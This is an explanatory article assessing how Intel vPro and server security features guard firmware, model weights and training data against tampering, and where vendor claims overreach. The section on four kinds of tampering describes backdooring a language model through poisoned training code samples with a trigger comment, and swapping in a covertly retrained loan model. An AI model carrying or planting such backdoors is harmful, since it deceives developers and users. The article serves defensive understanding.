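# Hardware security features such as Intel vPro against tampering with firmware, model weights and training data

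## Firmware, model weights and the ways each can be tampered with

Platform security refers to functions in a computer's processor, chipset and firmware that check software before it runs, or isolate one program's memory from another's, without relying on the operating system. Intel vPro, a brand for business PCs, includes more than thirty of these functions, and servers have their own. Engineers designed most of these functions to protect passwords, disk-encryption keys and cloud customers' data, but vendors now also offer them as protection for machine-learning models. In the white paper *Intel vPro Security Overview* (2024), Intel promises "hardware-based protection for AI models and associated data at all stages of execution". Judging that promise requires knowing what "protection" covers at each stage.

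A model consists of code that does arithmetic and weights, the learned numbers the code operates on. A large language model has billions of weights. The developer sets them by training, which means running a program over many examples and adjusting the weights until the output improves. Changing the weights changes what the model does. Anyone who controls the software underneath the model can change the weights, or ignore them and substitute an output, so an inquiry into tampering has to start with the firmware that runs when the machine is switched on.

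### From power-on to a running model

1. The processor fetches its first instructions from a flash chip on the motherboard. This is the boot firmware: firmware is software that sits on a device's own chips and runs before or beneath the operating system. On nearly all current PCs and servers it follows a standard called UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface), though people still call it the BIOS after its predecessor. It sets up memory and devices.
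2. During this set-up the firmware also leaves some code behind in a reserved part of memory, for use in System Management Mode (SMM). Certain hardware events make the processor suspend the operating system, run this code and then resume as if nothing had happened.
3. The firmware loads the bootloader, a small program on disk whose job is to find and start the operating system.
4. The operating system takes charge of files, drivers and memory. On a server it often runs above a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones.
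5. The model loader, an ordinary program, opens the file of weights and arranges the numbers into arrays.
6. The loader puts the arrays in main memory and, if the machine has a graphics processor (GPU), copies them into the GPU's memory. The processor or GPU then reads them again and again as the model works.

Each stage can alter the next before handing over to it, so an attacker gains more from an early stage than from a late one. An operating system cannot reliably verify the firmware beneath it, because the firmware controls the information the operating system receives. SMM is a particular problem because it stays active for as long as the machine is on. According to the white paper, before Intel added restrictions, any code in SMM could allocate memory as it needed, so an attacker there might inspect the operating system and inject malware. The same attacker could also reach model weights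 in main memory. GPUs, network cards and drives also have their own firmware, which the list above omits.

### Terms for checking software

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one bit of the file changes the string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a hash can identify a file of weights that is several hundred gigabytes in size.

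To make a digital signature, the publisher computes it from the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the private key's holder signed exactly those bytes. The signature is only as secure as the hash it is computed from. Intel's *Platform Security Report* (2026) describes a case called EntrySign, in which AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors checked signatures on microcode, the updatable code inside the processor, with a function too weak to rule out forgeries. An attacker could potentially make a patch that the processor would accept as AMD's own. Intel competes with AMD and its report dwells on AMD's flaws, but researchers at Google found this one in 2025.

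The root of trust is the component that makes the first check. Nothing checks it, so every later check depends on the assumption that it is correct. On a vPro PC, Intel Boot Guard is the root of trust for the firmware, using keys stored in fuses inside the hardware.

A measurement is a hash of code or data that the machine records so that later changes can be detected. A reference value is the measurement that an untampered component should give. Measuring alone does not prevent tampering, because a machine can record the hash of an altered bootloader and still run the bootloader. Machines usually keep measurements in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or equivalent firmware that also stores keys and signs reports about what it holds. Intel builds a TPM into vPro PCs under the name Platform Trust Technology.

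Attestation is a signed report of measurements that shows a remote party, the verifier, what a machine loaded. The verifier compares the report with its reference values. The word has another meaning in AI governance, and sales material can switch between the two meanings. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* defines attestation as technical assurances about properties such as a model's performance, fairness and robustness, none of which can be established by a signed list of hashes.

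A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the host system should not be able to read or change. According to RAND, the hardware encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only for computation, which protects them even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. RAND also repeats a claim by the vendor Vaultody, a digital asset custodian, that TEEs are tamper-proof against physical access. Intel makes the more modest claim that a TEE is only as secure as the hardware and firmware under it. It counts 31 vulnerabilities in its own TEE firmware between 2023 and 2025, including five found by outsiders.

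### What vPro is, and what it leaves to servers

Intel's *The PC platform IT trusts. Built for the age of AI* describes vPro as a platform of hardware and firmware technologies for business PCs that improves security, remote management and reliability. A vPro PC needs an eligible Intel processor, a supported operating system, Intel networking chips and additions to the firmware. Much of vPro has little to do with tampering, such as the ability of an IT department to reach and repair a PC whose operating system will not start.

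Intel sorts the security functions into three groups:

- Below-the-OS security covers the start-up sequence and SMM. It includes Boot Guard, a companion called BIOS Guard that restricts who may rewrite the firmware's flash chip, and the built-in TPM.
- Application and data protection uses virtualisation to separate workloads from the main operating system, stops plug-in devices from reading memory without permission, and encrypts memory.
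- Advanced threat protection looks for malware while it runs, using signals from the processor, and blocks some ways of hijacking a program's sequence of instructions.

Intel says on its vPro security page that every PC built with vPro includes the collection of security features, but they may not all be switched on. The PC maker has to configure them, as Intel acknowledges in a post on how Windows recognises a well-protected PC, and some work only with supporting software. For example, one feature that guards kernel code needs a hypervisor that supports it.

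Intel's TEEs are a separate product line from vPro. Software Guard Extensions (SGX) isolates part of one application, while Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) isolates a whole virtual machine, making it a confidential virtual machine. The vPro white paper mentions neither, and Intel's 2026 report covers them in a different chapter.

Intel's list of processors that support SGX includes only Xeon families, though Intel warns that older chips may be missing. The newest processors on the list launched in the third quarter of 2024. Core processors, the kind in most business PCs, once had SGX, but Intel discontinued it on that line.

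It is harder to tell which processors have TDX, because Intel's documents differ. Intel's description of the technology names only Xeon server families. According to its support pages, TDX became generally available with 5th Gen Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6, and the 4th Gen had it only in custom parts for selected cloud providers. But an Intel compatibility table lists support across a wide range of 4th Gen chips and seems to include Xeon W, a workstation line. For PCs, the security chapter of the datasheet for the first Core Ultra processors (Intel, 2025) has headings for Boot Guard, BIOS Guard and the built-in TPM, but none for SGX or TDX. It does have a heading for Total Memory Encryption – Multi-Key, which TDX requires, so the presence of that feature on a laptop's specification sheet doesn't mean that the laptop has TDX.

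A current vPro PC with a Core Ultra processor probably has neither TEE. This is an inference from lists and headings, and it may not hold for workstations. Anyone whose plans depend on this should look up the exact processor model.

The PC features that sound most like a TEE do not provide the same protection. Total Memory Encryption encrypts everything in main memory, which stops a thief from reading a dump of a stolen machine's memory. It does not stop malware on a running machine, because the processor decrypts the contents for any software with permission to read them, and a compromised operating system has that permission. Virtualisation can keep a model away from malware in the main operating system, but the hypervisor can still read the model's memory, which TDX prevents.

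### Four kinds of tampering

Firmware runs before the operating system. An attacker who already controls the operating system may be able to write a modified firmware image to the motherboard's flash chip. The modified firmware then patches the operating system at every start, and reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk does not remove it. SMM offers a similar foothold. Intel's 2026 report cites SinkClose, a flaw in AMD processors going back to 2006, which researchers at the security firm IOActive disclosed in 2024. It let an attacker who already had high privileges on the machine move into SMM and potentially install malware that survived a reinstallation. From SMM, the attacker could steal the weights or falsify the model's answers without touching the weight file.

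An attacker needs only write access to storage to tamper with model weights or training data. Someone who can write to a company's model server might replace the approved weights with a copy trained slightly further to approve loan applications containing a certain phrase. The file's name and size would stay the same, and the model would perform as before on the usual tests. Similarly, an insider could change the labels on a few thousand training images after the team has reviewed them.

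Model weights can be altered in memory after they are loaded, while the file on disk remains correct. A hash that the loader computed while reading the file would not reveal the change, which might come from a malicious program or a memory fault. Even one flipped bit can make a weight enormous. Many models store each weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits. The weight 0.5 is 2⁻¹, and the format encodes this exponent as 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first of those eight bits changes the exponent field to 254 and the weight to 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can dominate every sum it enters.

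The fourth kind is harmful behaviour learned through data poisoning, which means planting training examples that make the trained model misbehave. An attacker might publish code samples in which a particular comment always precedes an insecure way of handling passwords, and wait for a developer to collect them from the web. The model learns the association and writes insecure code whenever a user's file contains the comment. Hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger is called a backdoor. The attacker needs no access to the developer's machines. The developer's own training program produces the weights, and the developer will sign them without knowing about the backdoor.

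The loan example also ends in a backdoor, so a backdoor alone does not show whether someone tampered with the model file or poisoned the training data. The two differ in timing. The man who replaced the loan model did so after the company had approved a version, so checking the file against a hash of that version would reveal the change. The poisoned code samples were already in the data when the developer approved them. A hash will likewise reveal an insider's relabeling of images only if the team recorded it when it reviewed the data. If the team first recorded one a week later, after he had changed the labels, the altered data would pass every later check.

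### Departure from an approved state

To verify a file or program against a stored hash, someone first approves a version *x* and records its hash, *H(x)*. Later, a machine computes the hash of the version it finds, *x′*, and compares *H(x′)* with *H(x)*. If they match, *x′* is for all practical purposes the same as *x*, but the check doesn't show whether *x* should have been approved. A signature check is looser because it accepts anything the key's holder ever signed, which may include an old version with a known flaw.

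Product language can blur the difference between unaltered and secure. Intel's white paper says that Trusted Execution Technology, a vPro feature that measures the launch of the operating system, allows a check against a "known good" sequence. "Good" here means that someone recorded the sequence as the expected one. Intel also offers a service for new PCs in transit, which produces a signed report if anyone has opened the case, changed the firmware or swapped the drive since the PC left the manufacturer. The service compares the PC with its state at the factory, so it would miss a fault that was already present then. The SinkClose flaw was part of AMD's genuine hardware for nearly two decades, so a search for departures from the genuine product would not have found it.

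Comparing measurements can also raise false alarms. A routine firmware update changes the measurements just as an attack does, so a mismatch proves only that something differs from the reference values, which someone has to keep current. Like comparison, isolation can't detect a model that was backdoored beforehand, because a TEE protects a backdoored model from interference just as it protects a sound one.

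Threat detection needs no approved copy for comparison, because it judges how programs behave on a processor. Intel's white paper cites a 24 per cent improvement in protection against ransomware, from a test that Intel commissioned. Ransomware does unusual things such as encrypting a whole disk, whereas a backdoored model performs the same multiplications as a clean one with slightly different numbers. There is therefore little reason to expect processor signals to reveal the difference. The white paper does not claim that they can, and it leaves defence against data poisoning and the scanning of models for malware to products from specialised software companies.

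## Matching vPro and server features to the tampering they could stop

A security feature helps only if it blocks the attacker's access to his target when he tries to change it. Most features on a list of thirty would have no bearing on any one attack, so it is easier to start with what the attacker can already write to. The man who replaced the loan model needed only write access to the company's storage. Boot Guard would have verified the server's firmware as genuine and let the machine start, and the machine would then have loaded his weights.

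### Five attackers and what they can reach

Malware with administrator rights can do almost anything the operating system can do, including editing a weight file or writing to the memory of other programs. Drive encryption doesn't stop it, because the operating system decrypts files for any program with permission to open them. Someone who logs in with an administrator's stolen password can do the same and attracts less notice. Dell's *Securing AI at the Endpoint* warns that attackers with valid credentials can stay hidden for months.

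A thief who has the machine but not the password can remove the drive, or cut the power and read the memory chips before their contents fade (a cold boot attack). Either method lets him steal model weights. Tampering with the weights matters only if the machine goes back to its owner, so the case to plan for is a laptop left in a hotel room for an evening.

A supplier who tampers with a product does so before the owner has an approved version to compare it with. The supplier might make the motherboard, write its firmware or publish the pretrained weights that a company downloads. For the newest vPro PCs, Intel offers an identifier in the silicon that lets a customer verify that the chip came through a fixed chain of sites in the United States, Ireland, Vietnam, Taiwan and Malaysia. The identifier provides no evidence about where the weights came from.

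A cloud operator owns the server, runs the hypervisor and employs the people who can open the case. The customer can't inspect any of this and so needs hardware that shuts the operator out.

The last attacker, an insider with signing authority, is the hardest to stop with hardware. Any check that accepts the company's signature will accept firmware, training code or a finished model that the insider has signed. Dell puts the average cost of a malicious insider attack at $4.99 million and notes that such insiders can work anywhere in the hardware, software or model supply chain. The defences are mostly organisational, such as requiring at least two people to approve each signature.

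### The features compared

In the table, "prevents" means that the feature stops tampering from taking effect through the route it guards. "Detects" means that it produces evidence, which a program or person must then act on. The entries are inferences from Intel's descriptions and assume that the feature is switched on and set up properly. "Stored weights or data" covers changes to files after they were approved, including the insider's relabelling of reviewed images. "Poisoned data" covers examples that an attacker planted before the developer collected them.

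| Feature | Machine | Firmware | Stored weights or data | Weights in memory | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot Guard | PC, server | prevents | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| BIOS Guard | PC | prevents | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Runtime BIOS Resilience (locks the memory map of SMM) | PC | prevents, while the machine runs | no effect | prevents access from SMM, if the PC maker sets that policy | no effect |
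| Trusted Execution Technology with a TPM | PC, server | detects | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| BitLocker (Windows drive encryption) with a TPM | PC | detects | prevents, until the drive is unlocked | no effect | no effect |
| Total Memory Encryption | PC, server | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| VT-x and VT-d (virtualisation), with the model in its own virtual machine | PC, server | no effect | no effect | prevents, if the main operating system cannot control that virtual machine | no effect |
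| Threat Detection Technology | PC | no effect | detects some malware | detects some malware | no effect |
| Platform Firmware Resilience | server | prevents | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| SGX or TDX | server | no effect | no effect | prevents changes by the host | no effect |
| TDX Connect | server | no effect | no effect | prevents changes on the link to a GPU | no effect |

Memory encryption does little to stop tampering because it hides weights from thieves but doesn't check whether anyone has changed them. However, Intel says it can help against attacks that move encrypted blocks from one place in memory to another.

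No feature in the table reliably detects an edit to a weight file on a running machine. The loader has to check the file's hash or signature to do that. The last column also contains no defences, and more features of the same kind would not help, because the developer approves poisoned examples along with the rest.

### A laptop, a training server and a rented GPU

Suppose an accountancy firm runs a small language model on vPro laptops so that clients' files never leave them. BitLocker protects against most of what a thief could do. A thief cannot make a chosen change to a weight file on a locked drive, and if he alters the boot software, the TPM should withhold the key that unlocks the drive. On the newest vPro PCs, a dedicated engine does the encryption. Todd Cramer of Intel writes in *Intel vPro Security Drives New AI PC Innovations with the Security Ecosystem* that this saves roughly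 75 per cent of the processor time BitLocker used to take. The firm therefore has less reason to turn encryption off, but malware can still reach the drive while the machine is in use.

To protect the model from malware, the firm can run it in a separate virtual machine, provided the hypervisor keeps the main operating system out of that machine's memory. In many ordinary setups, an administrator of the laptop also administers its virtual machines, so malware with administrator rights can reach inside them. The virtual machine's disk may also be a file on the laptop's own drive, so the loader inside should check the weights' hash each time it starts. Cramer recommends the same kind of separation for OpenClaw, an AI agent with wide privileges, but to protect the laptop from the agent.

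A company that trains a model on its own server has a different problem, because more people have legitimate access. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Intel sorts its data-centre security into four areas: protecting the platform from compromise at boot, confidential computing, enforcing safe software behaviour and speeding up encryption. The first is useful here because an implant in the server's firmware could alter every model trained there. Confidential computing, which uses TEEs, helps if the people who run the server are not the people who approve the training code. If they are the same people, they can't tamper through the host but can still do so through the code they sign.

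Neither measure protects the dataset on disk. The company should therefore put much of its effort into deciding who can write to the data after review, and into recording hashes at the review. An insider who can both change the data and approve the new hashes can bypass the hash check, so the two jobs should go to different people.

With a rented cloud GPU, the attacker to plan for is the operator, or someone who has broken into the operator's systems. vPro on the customer's own laptop does not protect the rented machine. The relevant feature is TDX, which removes the need to trust the operator's staff, the host firmware and the hypervisor. The customer still has to trust the guest operating system, so malware that gains administrator rights within the confidential virtual machine can change the weights.

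TDX alone protects work on the main processor. That could be enough for small inference models, which Intel gives as an example of work that may not need an accelerator. A large model needs the GPU, which must have its own TEE and a protected link to the processor. TDX Connect provides the link, but it requires a Xeon 6 with P-cores (Intel's faster type of core), an updated TDX module, an operating system that supports it and a sixth-generation PCIe device with a matching security protocol. In Intel's 2026 report, Microsoft describes its work to bring TDX Connect to Azure as in early development. A provider that advertises TDX may not offer TDX Connect, so a customer should ask whether the particular machine he is renting has all of these parts.

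### Detecting threats from processor signals

Threat Detection Technology (TDT) is the vPro feature that comes closest to detecting an attack in progress. It has two parts, and both depend on security software from another company. The first, Accelerated Memory Scanning, moves the search for known malware patterns in memory to the PC's integrated graphics chip. Intel says this typically lets security vendors scan four to seven times as much. The second collects signals from the processor while programs run and uses machine learning to compare them with profiles of ransomware and cryptocurrency-mining malware.

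The 24 per cent improvement that Intel quotes for ransomware comes from a March 2023 study by the testing firm SE Labs, which compared a PC with an 11th-generation Core i7 to PCs using four AMD processors. The study predates the Core Ultra chips that Intel's white paper advertises. Ransomware that encrypted a weight file might well set off an alarm, but an insider who copied a different file over it would use the same commands as someone installing an update.

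Intel's newer version, TDT-DTECT, traces the instructions that the processor executes and uses a deep-learning model to classify what the code is doing. Five security companies were evaluating it when Cramer wrote, and he expected the first commercial release, from ESET, in the second half of 2026. TDT-DTECT might catch a malicious program while it rewrites weights. Intel's slide lists "Trojans/backdoors" among the threats it can discover, but this means malware that lets an intruder into a computer, not hidden behaviour in a model. Intel trained the detector on x86 machine code, the instructions of a PC's main processor.

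### "At all stages of execution"

In its white paper, Intel promises protection for AI models at all stages of execution but gives little argument for it. Intel's *Modern AI PCs Need Advanced Security* (2025) is more specific. BitLocker, which runs faster with Intel's processor instructions for encryption, protects files on the drive. Total Memory Encryption protects models against cold boot attacks. Encrypted virtual machines in Windows 11 help protect a running model and its data in memory.

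This is a reasonable account of how to keep a model secret from a thief, but it has gaps on how to keep the model unaltered. The drive is unlocked whenever the model is in use, so locking it doesn't prevent tampering then, and a cold boot attack reads memory rather than changing it. The remaining feature, a virtual machine, can protect the model from malware if someone has put the model inside it and blocked the main operating system from accessing it.

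The word "execution" also leaves out everything before the model runs. Intel says in an e-book on Windows 11 security that its software partners put guardrails around language models to prevent data poisoning. Guardrails usually filter prompts and answers after the model has been trained, so they might block some of what a poisoned model produces, but not the poisoning itself.

In one place, Intel's 2026 report makes the more careful claim that silicon can secure "key attack surfaces for client AI inferencing" (running a finished model). Another slide in the same deck, which Intel marks for sales use, extends the claim to "the client AI lifecycle". The report's claims about training and fine-tuning appear in its chapter on SGX and TDX, which are server features.

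The e-book also claims a 70 per cent reduction in attack surface, based on a study Intel commissioned from IOActive (2023). The study compared PCs with 13th-generation Core processors with four-year-old Intel PCs. The figure does not measure the chance that an attack on a model would fail.

### The figure of 150 ATT&CK techniques

Intel's best-known evidence comes from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government and maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques attackers have used in real intrusions. In a sales sheet, Intel (2025) says only vPro "has been mapped to 150 mitigations" in ATT&CK and 30 in ATLAS, a similar catalogue for attacks on AI systems. The two figures have different origins.

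MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a privately funded non-profit according to its *Mappings Explorer*, produced the ATT&CK mappings. In *Stacked Defense from the Hardware Up* (2025), Tiffany Bergeron, who leads the Center's mapping work, names four partners: Intel, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and AttackIQ, which sells software for simulating attacks. CrowdStrike counts itself and Intel among the project's main research sponsors, so companies whose products the Center was assessing helped to pay for the assessment. This is a reason to read the entries themselves, which the Center has published along with its method, but it doesn't make the mappings wrong.

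The Center began with hardware features that Windows 11, Microsoft Defender or CrowdStrike's Falcon already used. It read the public documentation for each combination of hardware and software to identify the ATT&CK techniques that the combination addressed. It then recorded whether the combination could protect against a technique, detect it or respond to it, and scored how well. For protection, the Center's *Scoring Rubric* reserves "significant" for high coverage that works within seconds or a few minutes, and uses "minimal" for low coverage. According to its *Mappings Use Cases*, a mapping conveys "at least partial" protection, detection or response. A technique can therefore count towards the 150 even if the PC would only raise an alert.

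The Center's public list has 261 mappings: 133 for threat protection, 60 for virtualisation, 52 for trusted computing and 16 for encryption. The total of 150 is smaller because it counts each technique once. Bergeron attributes coverage of more than 90 techniques to one combination, TDT with Falcon's memory scanner. In that combination, the hardware speeds up scanning and CrowdStrike's software recognises the attack. Intel's 2026 report nevertheless describes the 150 techniques as "mitigated in hardware".

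The Center also left out anything that Windows or Falcon could do without the hardware. This was a sensible limit, but it means buyers can't see how many of the 150 the same software would cover on a PC without vPro, the comparison they would most like to have.

For tampering, a few entries are more informative than the total. The Center gives "significant" protection scores to four techniques aimed at firmware and the boot process, citing Secure Boot (which checks signatures on boot software), Boot Guard and related features. Its explanation, the same for all four, suits the motherboard's firmware well and also covers the boot drivers on plug-in cards. It does not mention firmware that runs inside a drive, although one of the four techniques targets component firmware. The entry nearest to editing a weight file is Stored Data Manipulation, for which BitLocker scores "partial". The Center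 comments that BitLocker can protect stored data "until it is unlocked".

*Intel AI PCs Deliver an Industry Validated Defense vs Real World Attacks*, by Todd Cramer, Ajit Joshi and two other Intel employees, reports that MITRE emulated around 20 techniques with AttackIQ's tools on a Dell Latitude with a Core Ultra processor. That is about 13 per cent of the 150, and the rest were assessed from documents. This account does not support the claim in Intel's Windows e-book that the system has been "tested and proven to protect against over 150 real-world cyberattack techniques".

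Cramer and colleagues make a practical case for the project. Security teams already use ATT&CK to see which attacks their software covers, but before the mappings they could not see what the hardware in their PCs added. With the mappings, a team can put hardware and software defences on one dashboard and judge whether a newer PC would help against the attacks the team faces. In their example, Windows isolates a user's biometric data from malware, Defender scans memory for the next stage of the attack, and TDT helps catch the ransomware if it starts encrypting. They acknowledge that security software may stop some attacks without the hardware.

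This is a fair argument for using the mappings to manage a fleet of PCs, but it depends on the features being active. Intel's sales sheet says its built-in protections need no extra setup. Prelude, a company that works with Intel to check whether the features are active, reports that gaps arise when settings change over time or when nobody activates a feature.

### Intel's own mappings to ATLAS

ATLAS deals more directly with tampering with models. insideHPC's *The Importance of Protecting AI Models* (2024) reports that by April 2024 ATLAS listed more than 60 ways to attack an AI model, including poisoning its training data. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has since helped to expand the list, so Intel's thirty or so entries are part of a growing total.

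Intel made these mappings itself, according to Cramer and colleagues, who promise a second post on how silicon protects models and data. Searches in October 2026 found neither that post nor a public list of the entries, so outsiders cannot tell which entries, if any, concern altered weights or poisoned data. Intel is also inconsistent about what it is counting. The sales sheet calls the entries mitigations, while the Windows e-book calls them attack tactics for which the hardware "can provide mitigations", which would allow one feature to account for many attacks.

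For each ATT&CK entry, the Center published the technique's number, the hardware feature, the software that uses it and a score. A buyer who hears the ATLAS figure could ask Intel for the same details, starting with any entries on training data or model weights.

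## Protecting firmware from being replaced or altered

A program that checks a model's weights runs on an operating system, which relies on the firmware that started it. An attacker who replaces the firmware can make any later check on that machine produce whatever result the attacker wants. On a vPro PC, Boot Guard checks the first part of the firmware, BIOS Guard controls who can write firmware to the flash chip, and Secure Boot checks the software that the firmware starts. Two other features limit what the firmware can do once the operating system is running. All of these features depend on work by the PC maker, and many recent failures began with that work.

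### Boot Guard and the first instructions

Before the processor runs any of the motherboard's firmware, Boot Guard checks the Initial Boot Block, the first portion to run after power-on. Intel explains in a white paper on vPro's below-the-OS security that Boot Guard does not stop anyone from writing to this block. It only checks the block at the next start, so an attacker could overwrite the flash chip and leave the PC unable to start.

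The check follows a chain of keys, which the firmware security company Binarly describes in *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023):

1. In the factory, the PC maker programs the hash of its root public key into fuses in the chipset. Nobody can reprogram these fuses later.
2. The flash chip holds a Key Manifest, which the maker has signed with its root private key. The manifest contains the hash of a second public key.
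3. The flash chip also holds a Boot Policy Manifest, which the maker has signed with the second key. It contains the hash of the approved Initial Boot Block.
4. At power-on, a small module of Intel-signed code checks the root key against the fuses, then the two manifests, and finally the block itself.

The PC maker also decides what happens when the check fails. In verify mode, the processor doesn't run an altered block. In measure mode, Boot Guard records the block's hash in the TPM and lets the machine start even if the firmware has been altered, so the owner learns of the change only if someone reads the record. A maker can use both modes together. The owner can't change the policy because it is in the fuses, so anyone buying PCs to run a sensitive model should ask for verify mode before paying.

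Boot Guard checks only the first block of firmware. That block then has to check the next part, and so on up to the bootloader, using code that the PC maker supplies. LogoFAIL, a group of flaws that Binarly disclosed in late 2023, exposed a gap in these later checks. Many PCs display the maker's logo as they start, and the firmware of some accepted a logo image without checking its signature. An attacker could use a malicious image to exploit flaws in the code that displayed it and take control after Boot Guard had verified the first block. The flaws affected code from all three of the main firmware suppliers, and PC makers had to fix them with firmware updates for each model.

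An attacker with physical access to the machine can also try to disrupt the firmware check electrically. A brief change in voltage or clock speed can make a chip skip an instruction, including the one that rejects bad firmware. Intel has built a detection circuit into the PC's security coprocessor since the 12th generation of Core processors. When the circuit detects such a glitch, it cuts the coprocessor's core off from the rest of the hardware.

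### BIOS Guard and the flash chip

LoJax, reported in 2018, was the first UEFI firmware implant that researchers found in a real attack. Its operators already had administrator rights in Windows and used them to write a malicious module to flash chips that the PC makers had left poorly protected. In 2022, Kaspersky reported MoonBounce, a stealthier implant hidden inside an existing firmware component on a single machine.

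BIOS Guard stops attackers from rewriting the firmware chip through the operating system. In the older design Intel describes, code in System Management Mode (SMM) authenticated each firmware update and then opened the chip for writing. A flaw anywhere in that code could let an attacker rewrite the firmware. With BIOS Guard, only a module that Intel has signed and the hardware has verified can open the chip, and the same module authenticates the update. SMM code still takes part in the update but cannot interfere with it.

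Someone who opens the case and connects a programming device to the firmware chip bypasses the processor, so BIOS Guard can't stop him. Boot Guard should detect the change if he alters the first block of firmware. If he alters only a later part, detection depends on how thoroughly the maker's firmware checks itself.

BIOS Guard also cannot determine whether an authentic update is safe. Binarly, which sells tools for scanning firmware, estimates that about 20 per cent of firmware updates contain at least two or three vulnerabilities that were already public.

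### Secure Boot and its lists

Secure Boot takes over when the firmware is ready to start other software. It checks the signatures on drivers from plug-in cards, on firmware tools and on the bootloader, which then checks the operating system. Microsoft (2025) describes the keys and lists it uses, all of them in the PC's firmware:

- The Platform Key usually belongs to the hardware maker and controls the keys below it.
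- Key Enrollment Keys belong to Microsoft and sometimes the PC maker. Anyone who holds one can change the two lists that follow.
- The Allowed Signature Database, or DB, contains the certificates and hashes of software that may run.
- The Disallowed Signature Database, or DBX, contains the certificates and hashes of software that may not run, even if DB would allow it.

Most PCs arrive with Microsoft's certificates in DB. One set covers Windows and another covers software from other companies, such as Linux bootloaders and recovery tools. According to the security company ESET, Microsoft therefore in effect decides what most PCs may run at start-up. A company that uses only Windows can remove much of the risk by turning off trust in the third-party certificates, if the firmware allows it. Most Linux servers need those certificates, but a company can instead replace the Platform Key on a training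 server with its own and approve only the bootloaders it uses. This is more work but leaves fewer signers to trust.

DBX has little room. According to Red Hat figures quoted by ESET, revoking the software affected by BootHole, a flaw disclosed in 2020, took three certificates and 150 hashes, which filled about 10 of the 32 kilobytes that a typical PC reserves for DBX. Microsoft and Linux developers have since added revocation by version number, which can reject all versions of a program older than a stated one. Software written before the new scheme doesn't apply it.

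### Limits on System Management Mode

By default, firmware code running in SMM has full read and write access to all the hardware in the machine, although Intel says it needs far less. Runtime BIOS Resilience locks the map of memory that SMM can use, so an attacker cannot add the operating system's memory to the map later. System Resources Defense limits access to other hardware by running most SMM code with reduced privileges and applying a policy on which resources the code may access.

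The PC maker writes both policies. If the maker's memory map gives SMM access to the operating system's memory, locking the map leaves that memory exposed. Intel therefore offers a System Security Report, which the operating system receives once, early in start-up, and which describes what SMM is allowed to access. The report works only if the system starts through Trusted Execution Technology (TXT), which measures the launch.

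### Devices that read memory before the operating system loads

Graphics cards, drives and many other devices can read and write main memory without involving the processor, which is called direct memory access (DMA). A malicious device in a Thunderbolt port could use DMA to copy or change whatever is in memory. Intel processors defend against this with VT-d, an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) that confines each device to the memory it is allowed to use. Windows relies on VT-d for Kernel DMA Protection, but this only takes effect once Windows starts, so the firmware has to turn on VT-d to protect memory before then.

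In December 2025, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, announced that some motherboard firmware reported that DMA protection was active when it had not set up the IOMMU correctly (*Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards*, 2025). Someone with physical access and a malicious PCIe device could therefore read or change memory before the operating system's defences loaded. Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi of Riot Games, a video game company, found the problem on boards from ASRock, ASUS, Gigabyte and MSI.

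The makers have issued firmware updates, but on affected ASUS boards the owner must also set IOMMU DMA Protection to "Enable with Full Protection". ASUS's list of affected boards includes some with the W480, W680 and W790 chipsets, which Intel sells for workstations, so the flaw matters to people who train models at their desks. CERT/CC still listed the status of Dell, HP and Lenovo as unknown when it last revised the notice.

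### What to switch on and how to confirm it

Intel lists Boot Guard, BIOS Guard and both SMM features as on by default, but says each needs work in the PC maker's firmware. The simplest way to get most of them is to buy a Secured-core PC, Microsoft's label for machines that meet stricter hardware-security requirements. Intel lists Boot Guard, both SMM features and TXT as requirements for the label, but not BIOS Guard.

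| Feature | What the owner can do | How to confirm it | What depends on the PC maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot Guard | Choose a model that uses verify mode | On Linux, the open-source tool fwupd shows whether it is enabled and verifying. Otherwise, ask the maker | Programming the fuses and keeping the signing keys secret |
| BIOS Guard | Install firmware updates from the maker only | Ask the maker for confirmation by model | Building it into the firmware |
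| Secure Boot | Turn it on, set a firmware password and install DBX updates | Windows System Information shows its state, as does mokutil on Linux | A private Platform Key and firmware that accepts new certificates |
| SMM limits | Choose a Secured-core PC | Windows System Information lists SMM protections | The policy that the features lock |
| DMA protection at boot | Turn on VT-d and pre-boot DMA protection in the firmware settings | Compare the firmware version with the maker's security notices | Starting the IOMMU correctly |

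Software checks of this kind are limited because they depend on what the firmware reports. The IOMMU flaw made a plausible report wrong without any attacker, and altered firmware could falsify its reports deliberately.

### Leaked and shared keys

Boot Guard accepts any firmware signed with the right keys, so it fails if someone steals them. In March 2023, the extortion group Money Message targeted MSI, a Taiwanese maker of motherboards and laptops. Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report* says the group claimed to have 1.5 terabytes of data and demanded $4 million. The group later began to publish the data, in which Binarly found private keys for signing the firmware images of 57 products and Boot Guard keys for 166 products. Computing reported Boot Guard keys for 116 products, based on Binarly's early analysis.

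The leak affected devices from other manufacturers besides MSI because manufacturers had shared keys. Binarly warned that Boot Guard might not be effective on some devices with 11th, 12th and 13th generation Intel processors, including devices from Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro. After a leak connected with Lenovo in September 2022, Binarly had likewise seen the exposed keys in other makers' products. It compared the firmware images on MSI's website with earlier releases and concluded that the intruders had planted no malicious code in them.

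An owner cannot fix this with an update, because the fuses on an affected machine are permanently set to accept the leaked key. The owner can either replace the machine or treat it as one without Boot Guard. If the machine stays in use, BIOS Guard and physical security become more important, because an attacker still has to get malicious firmware onto the chip.

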